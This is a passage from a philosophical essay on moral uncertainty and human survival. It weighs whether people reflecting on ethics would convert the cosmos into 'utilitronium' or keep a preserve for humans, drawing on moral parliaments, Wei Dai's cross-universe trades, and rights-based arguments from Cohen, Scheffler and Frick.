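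"Preserving humanity" can mean preserving a civilization that can reflect on morality, the human species, or the people now alive. The option-value argument directly supports only the first. It supports preserving the species for as long as humans are the best available learners, or a human future might still turn out to be what matters. It gives the people now alive very little protection, since some of them could die early without endangering the moral inquiry. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that consistent impartial utilitarians would have no inherent preference for human successors over artificial ones. It still treats extinction as a disaster for the people alive when it happened, because of what they would lose, not because of anything they might have discovered.

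## What happens to humans once the uncertainty shrinks

An inquiry that gives people a reason to keep humans alive will eventually end, so its likely outcome matters a great deal. The conversion case assumed 60% credence in total utilitarianism, a 50% chance of learning which theory is true, a 5% risk of losing everything and no available preserve. Under those assumptions, waiting was worth 0.76 and converting at once was worth 0.6. These figures measure how well people can expect to do by the standard of whichever theory is true, not the chance that humans will be alive at the end.

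| What happens during the wait | Probability | What people then choose | Humans at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster | 0.05 | nothing | dead |
| People learn that total utilitarianism is true | 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.285 | CONVERT | replaced by utilitronium |
| People learn that the survival theory is true | 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.19 | NEVER | alive |
| People learn nothing | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 | CONVERT, because total utilitarianism is still more probable | replaced by utilitronium |

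Utilitronium therefore replaces humans with probability 0.76, a disaster kills them with probability 0.05, and they survive with probability 0.19. The probability of replacement equals the value of waiting only because the probability of learning is one half. In the last row, the survival theory is true with probability 0.4, so people wrongly end humanity with probability 0.19.

Better inquiry can raise the probability that humans survive, but only to 0.38, even if people are certain to learn the truth. If the wait were also perfectly safe, the probability would be 0.4, which is the credence people initially gave the survival theory.

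For people who lean against total utilitarianism, waiting makes humans less safe. Suppose their credence in it is 40%. Without the chance to learn, they would choose NEVER, which is worth 0.6 to them, and humans would be sure to survive. Waiting is again worth 0.76, so they should wait. But waiting brings a 0.19 chance that they will discover that total utilitarianism is true and convert everyone, as well as the 0.05 chance of disaster.

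### Adding a preserve

Suppose SPLIT becomes available at the final choice, perhaps because people have worked out how to stop the converting machines at a boundary. Those who have learned nothing will choose it, because they value SPLIT at almost 1 and CONVERT at only 0.6. Humans then survive with probability 0.19 + 0.475 = 0.665. People who have learned that total utilitarianism is true still choose CONVERT, because by their view a preserve means 10⁴⁵ fewer good lives with no benefit to offset the loss.

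Even if SPLIT is available from the start, people torn between hedonium and richer minds would want to wait, because they value waiting at about 0.81 and SPLIT at 0.7. Waiting would lower humans' chance of survival from 1 to 0.665, because people might learn from the inquiry that total utilitarianism is true and the preserve is a waste.

People could prevent this by guaranteeing the preserve before they inquire. The guarantee would reduce the total by one part in 10¹¹ in the branch with probability 0.285, or by about three parts in a trillion in expectation. Someone who simply maximizes expected value would still refuse, because giving up an option can never raise expected value if nothing else changes. But the guarantee would be worth giving if it cut the risk of disaster from sabotage or war during the wait by even four parts in a trillion.

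### Parliaments that meet more than once

A moral parliament could provide the guarantee if its decisions lasted. Newberry and Ord largely set aside the question of when "moral elections are held", and treat the parliament as if it appears mid-session whenever a decision comes up. They list when to repeal its policies as an open question.

One possibility is to reassign the seats whenever credences change. Suppose the delegates use the Nash bargaining solution, under which humans keep one galaxy as long as credence in the survival theory is above 10⁻¹¹. If people learn nothing, the survival delegates still have 40 seats and humans get their preserve. If people learn that total utilitarianism is true, no survival delegates remain to object to CONVERT. Humans again survive with probability 0.665.

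A parliament of 100 would end the protection earlier, because a theory with much less than 1% credence would have no seat. Newberry and Ord note that one can enlarge the parliament to avoid fractions of a delegate. Giving one delegate to a theory with a credence of 10⁻¹¹ would require a parliament of a hundred billion.

The preserve could shrink even if nobody's credences changed. When the parties bargained over the Milky Way alone, survival delegates who wanted all of it for humans got two fifths. If each new session bargains only over what humans have left, humans keep two fifths of that each time, and have less than one star after 28 sessions. If the existing preserve stays in place whenever the parties fail to agree, the survival delegates can prevent this, but only while they still have seats.

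The alternative is a single binding agreement, made while credence in the survival theory is 40%, that humans keep one galaxy whatever the inquiry finds. Humans then survive the wait with probability 0.95. Both sides have good reason to sign. In the marketplace version of bargaining that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose, the survival theory's representative would begin with 40 billion galaxies and need only one, so she could offer the utilitarians the rest in return for a permanent guarantee.

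But their theory sets these shares by a person's credence at the time of the choice. If she is certain of total utilitarianism when she makes the final choice, her parliament has no survival representative to hold her to the guarantee. The binding parliament therefore works only if there is a reason to keep promises made to a theory she no longer believes.

A commenter on a 2014 post by Wei Dai pointed out that if the parliament decides only the next action, or only what to do for a limited period, its delegates cannot make trades across time that would be better according to every theory. If it decides everything at once, it has no obvious way to account for what people later learn about ethics. The commenter thought the best answer might be for delegates to bargain over policies that specify what to do for each way the credences could change, weighted by probability. Between the first two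 options, the commenter guessed that deciding everything at once was better.

The outcome depends on whose probabilities the delegates use. Suppose no preserve is available and the delegates compare an immediate lottery, with odds of 60 to 40 for CONVERT, to a policy of waiting, following the true theory if people learn it, and holding the same lottery if they don't. A survival delegate who is sure of her theory expects the inquiry to vindicate it, so she puts humans' chance of survival under the policy at 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 67%, instead of 40%. A utilitarian delegate who is equally sure of hers puts the chance of conversion at 76% instead of 60%. Both accept the policy, despite its risk of disaster, because each is sure the inquiry will favor her theory. But by the credences of the person they represent, the policy lowers humans' chance of survival from 40% to 38% and the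 chance of conversion from 60% to 57%.

### Dai's trade between universes

Dai's post was about trades that depend on facts nobody knows yet. In its example, Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future, and Eve is an egoist who mostly cares about the near future. They think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or an incomparably larger number. Tom agrees to give Eve his entire $1 million fortune if the universe is small, and Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom is glad to accept because an extra dollar could do so much more good in the large universe.

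Delegates in a moral parliament would make the same kind of deal. Utilitarian delegates would trade away their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Dai took cosmologists' best guess to be that our universe is small. If the deal is binding, people who give some credence to total utilitarianism should now act almost as though they gave it none.

This could save humans in the conversion case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is no preserve and that the parliament meets when the cosmos is equally likely to hold 10⁵⁶ good lives or a billion times as many. At 60% credence in total utilitarianism, holding a separate lottery for each cosmos would give humans a 40% chance of survival in either one. The delegates could instead agree on NEVER in the small cosmos and CONVERT in the large one. Humans' overall chance of survival would rise to 50%, and the expected number of good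 lives would rise by about two thirds, since nearly all of them are in the large cosmos. Both sides would gain even at 99% credence in total utilitarianism. Humans would then be safe in the small cosmos despite only 1% credence in the survival theory, but they would all die in the large one.

The answer changes if the delegates do not know whether the person they represent will be ordinary or powerful. Delegates for a theory of personal duty care equally about everyone's conduct, while utilitarians care about impact, most of which might come from a few people. If the least influential three quarters of people account for only 38% of all impact, both sides could gain from letting duty govern those people and utilitarianism govern the rest. Anyone able to convert 10¹¹ galaxies is among the most powerful people who will ever live, so under this deal utilitarianism would govern that decision.

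Dai found the original conclusion hard to believe, since he still seemed to care about how much value a small universe could contain. But a parliament that forbids such trades may choose an option that is worse than an alternative under some theories and better under none. In richard_ngo's (2019) forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called the puzzle a central open problem for the parliamentary model and was surprised that philosophers had written so little about it. One participant suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, or degree of preference for earlier benefits over later ones, but suspected that similar problems would return in another form. They would, because the trade in the conversion case works even without discounting, as long as scale matters under one theory and not under the other.

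In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. He suggests that they look for sources of value far greater than the happy lives our universe could hold, such as influencing larger universes in which ours is a simulation. This is very speculative, but it would give even a convinced utilitarian a reason to keep thinking before converting everything into happy lives, since a philosophical mistake could lose much more value than the galaxies could provide.

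A contributor to a later discussion proposed a different rule. Under it, a person should regard herself as bound by the contracts her subagents, the representatives of her moral theories, would have made earlier if they had had the empirical evidence she has now, rather than the ones they actually made on poorer evidence. If Tom and Eve had known the size of the universe, they would have had nothing to bet on, so Dai's deal lapses. In the example with two possible universes, humans' chance of survival returns to 40%.

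A contract for a preserve doesn't depend on the size of the universe. If the survival theory's subagents, when that theory had 40% credence, would have secured the preserve even with today's empirical evidence, the contract is still binding after credence in the theory has fallen to zero. The proposed rule therefore protects humans, but only because it updates the empirical evidence and keeps the earlier moral credences. It is hard to see why a bargain made in ignorance of ethics should be binding if it seems absurd to be bound by one made in ignorance of cosmology.

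A defender of the binding agreement could compare it to insurance. A homeowner cannot demand her premium back just because her house did not burn down. But she made her agreement with an insurer, who is someone else and carried a risk, so the comparison gives a weaker reason to keep an agreement between two of one's own opinions after giving one of them up.

### How sure anyone could become

The table assumes that people who learn the truth become certain of it. MacAskill argues that nobody should be completely certain of a moral view, because moral questions are difficult and people disagree widely about them. The remaining doubt doesn't protect humans if theories are compared on a common scale of lives. Under range normalization, it protects them until credence in the survival theory falls below 10⁻¹¹, but only if a preserve is an option.

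Suppose people hold a series of inquiries that are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Every verdict for total utilitarianism multiplies the odds in its favor by four. If its credence starts at 60%, ten unanimous verdicts for it would reduce the credence in the survival theory to about one in 1.6 million, and 18 would reduce it to below 10⁻¹¹.

But moral philosophers read the same books and learn from each other, so they may all be wrong in the same way. If there is even a 1% chance that a shared bias would produce verdicts for total utilitarianism whether or not it is true, no number of verdicts can push credence in the survival theory below about 0.7%. To get that credence below 10⁻¹¹, people would have to believe the chance of such a bias is less than about one in 67 billion. I doubt anyone could justify that figure. If people remain this fallible and a preserve is available,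 the 0.285 branch ends in SPLIT, and humans survive the wait with probability 0.95.

One could object that a method that gives so much to theories with tiny credences would also have to give a galaxy to anyone's theory that the cosmos needs a galaxy of temples, if its probability is above 10⁻¹¹. People who find this ridiculous may decide to ignore every credence below one in a million. A survival theory with 0.7% credence would still be included in the bargain, so humans would lose their protection only if people also became much more confident that they shared no bias.

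When a preserve is possible, lasting disagreement can protect humans. A person who treats other careful people's dissent as a sign that she may be wrong will never be certain, so humans will keep their preserve. Without a preserve, expecting disagreement to last is dangerous for humans. At a 5% risk of disaster, waiting beats converting at once only if the chance of learning the truth is above about 8%. People who expect philosophers to argue forever would have no reason to wait, and at 60% credence in total utilitarianism they would convert immediately.

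A contributor to the discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* is more hopeful about agreement. The contributor thinks Catholicism is false and would not survive reflection, so a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian would eventually want the same things. The contributor would also bet against hedonic utilitarianism, but considers it a much more open question, and thinks people can investigate it and act on what they find instead of gambling on the answer.

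But people may also disagree without doubting their own views. Hedging then gives neither side a reason to compromise, and whether humans survive depends on how much power believers in the survival theory have and what the two sides can trade.

### The charge of postponement

Critics can object that waiting only postpones the replacement of humans. A utilitarian can agree but deny that this is a fault, because the purpose of waiting was to find out what is right. If careful reflection shows that replacement is right, people should go ahead with it, since refusing regardless of the findings would defeat that purpose.

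Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a well-known puzzle that helps explain the reply. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts that are about to flood, and you don't know which. If you block the shaft they are in, you save them all. If you block the other one, they all die, and if you block neither, ten die. Blocking neither is sensible, although you know it isn't the best choice. But if someone then tells you where the miners are, leaving both shafts open out of respect for your earlier doubts would kill ten people for nothing. For someone who knows that total utilitarianism is true, keeping the preserve is the same kind of mistake, with 10⁴⁵ good lives at stake.

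I find the reply convincing for the 0.285 branch, in which people have learned that total utilitarianism is true. It doesn't cover the 0.475 branch, which makes up most of the 0.76. In that branch, people learned nothing and converted the cosmos because one theory was still somewhat more probable than the other. Offering SPLIT at the final choice removes the 0.475 and leaves the 0.285, so a utilitarian who relies on the value of good reflection should want SPLIT to be available to people whose reflection fails.

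### Reasons that do not depend on doubt

Even after good reflection, many people would reject conversion for reasons other than uncertainty. Someone certain of total utilitarianism as a theory of right action cannot accept these reasons, but someone certain only of its ranking of outcomes can still accept the ones based on rights. The other reasons are possible versions of the survival theory's claims.

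In the trolley case, killing George would violate his right against bodily harm, which he has not waived. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that dangling only his legs over the track, so that he survived and the trolley stopped after killing one stranger, would still violate that right. Some people who believe in a right not to be killed think it gives way when enough is at stake. Converting the last galaxy would produce about 10³⁵ good lives for each person killed, far above any threshold people usually have in mind. Believers in such a threshold can reply that it applies only to saving people who would otherwise die, and that creating any number of happy people does not count as saving them.

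This right protects people alive at the time who don't consent, but it doesn't protect the species. A utilitarian who respected it could encourage everyone not to have children, as in Shiller's proposal, and convert the Earth once the last person had died. Waiting a century would reduce total welfare by at most about one part in a hundred million.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a conservative attitude toward existing things of value. Someone who treasures a particular thing has a reason to keep it, even if she could replace it with something better. Applied to humanity, this reason counts against a gentle replacement as much as a violent one. It protects beings like present humans, but not radically alien descendants. The same attitude could also apply to the stars, in which case SPLIT would destroy much that is worth keeping.

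Attachment of this kind may still fail to protect humans if the gain in welfare is large enough. A person could be certain that both humanity and total welfare matter, and weigh them on a single scale. If she values humanity at 10¹³ lives, she will convert the last galaxy left to humans to gain 10⁴⁵ lives. To protect humans, she has to hold that no gain in welfare elsewhere can outweigh their survival, or give each value its own share of resources.

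Mogensen notes that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and that the key difference seems to be whether others survive them. Samuel Scheffler made this central to his account of why the future matters to us. He imagined people who would live out their natural lives but knew that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. He thought much of what they did, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to them. On this account, living people have a stake in later generations carrying on what they value. Every generation has the same reason to want successors, so the account supports preserving a continuing line of people. It rules out hedonium, which cannot carry on anything, more clearly than it rules out artificial minds that take up our projects.

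Johann Frick holds that humanity is itself valuable and that valuing it properly includes wanting it to last. This view gives a direct reason to preserve humanity, no matter how good its replacement would be or how settled the moral question is. But it does not specify how many humans there should be. Taken alone, it could permit killing nearly everyone and keeping a few thousand people to continue the species. The right not to be killed would forbid this.
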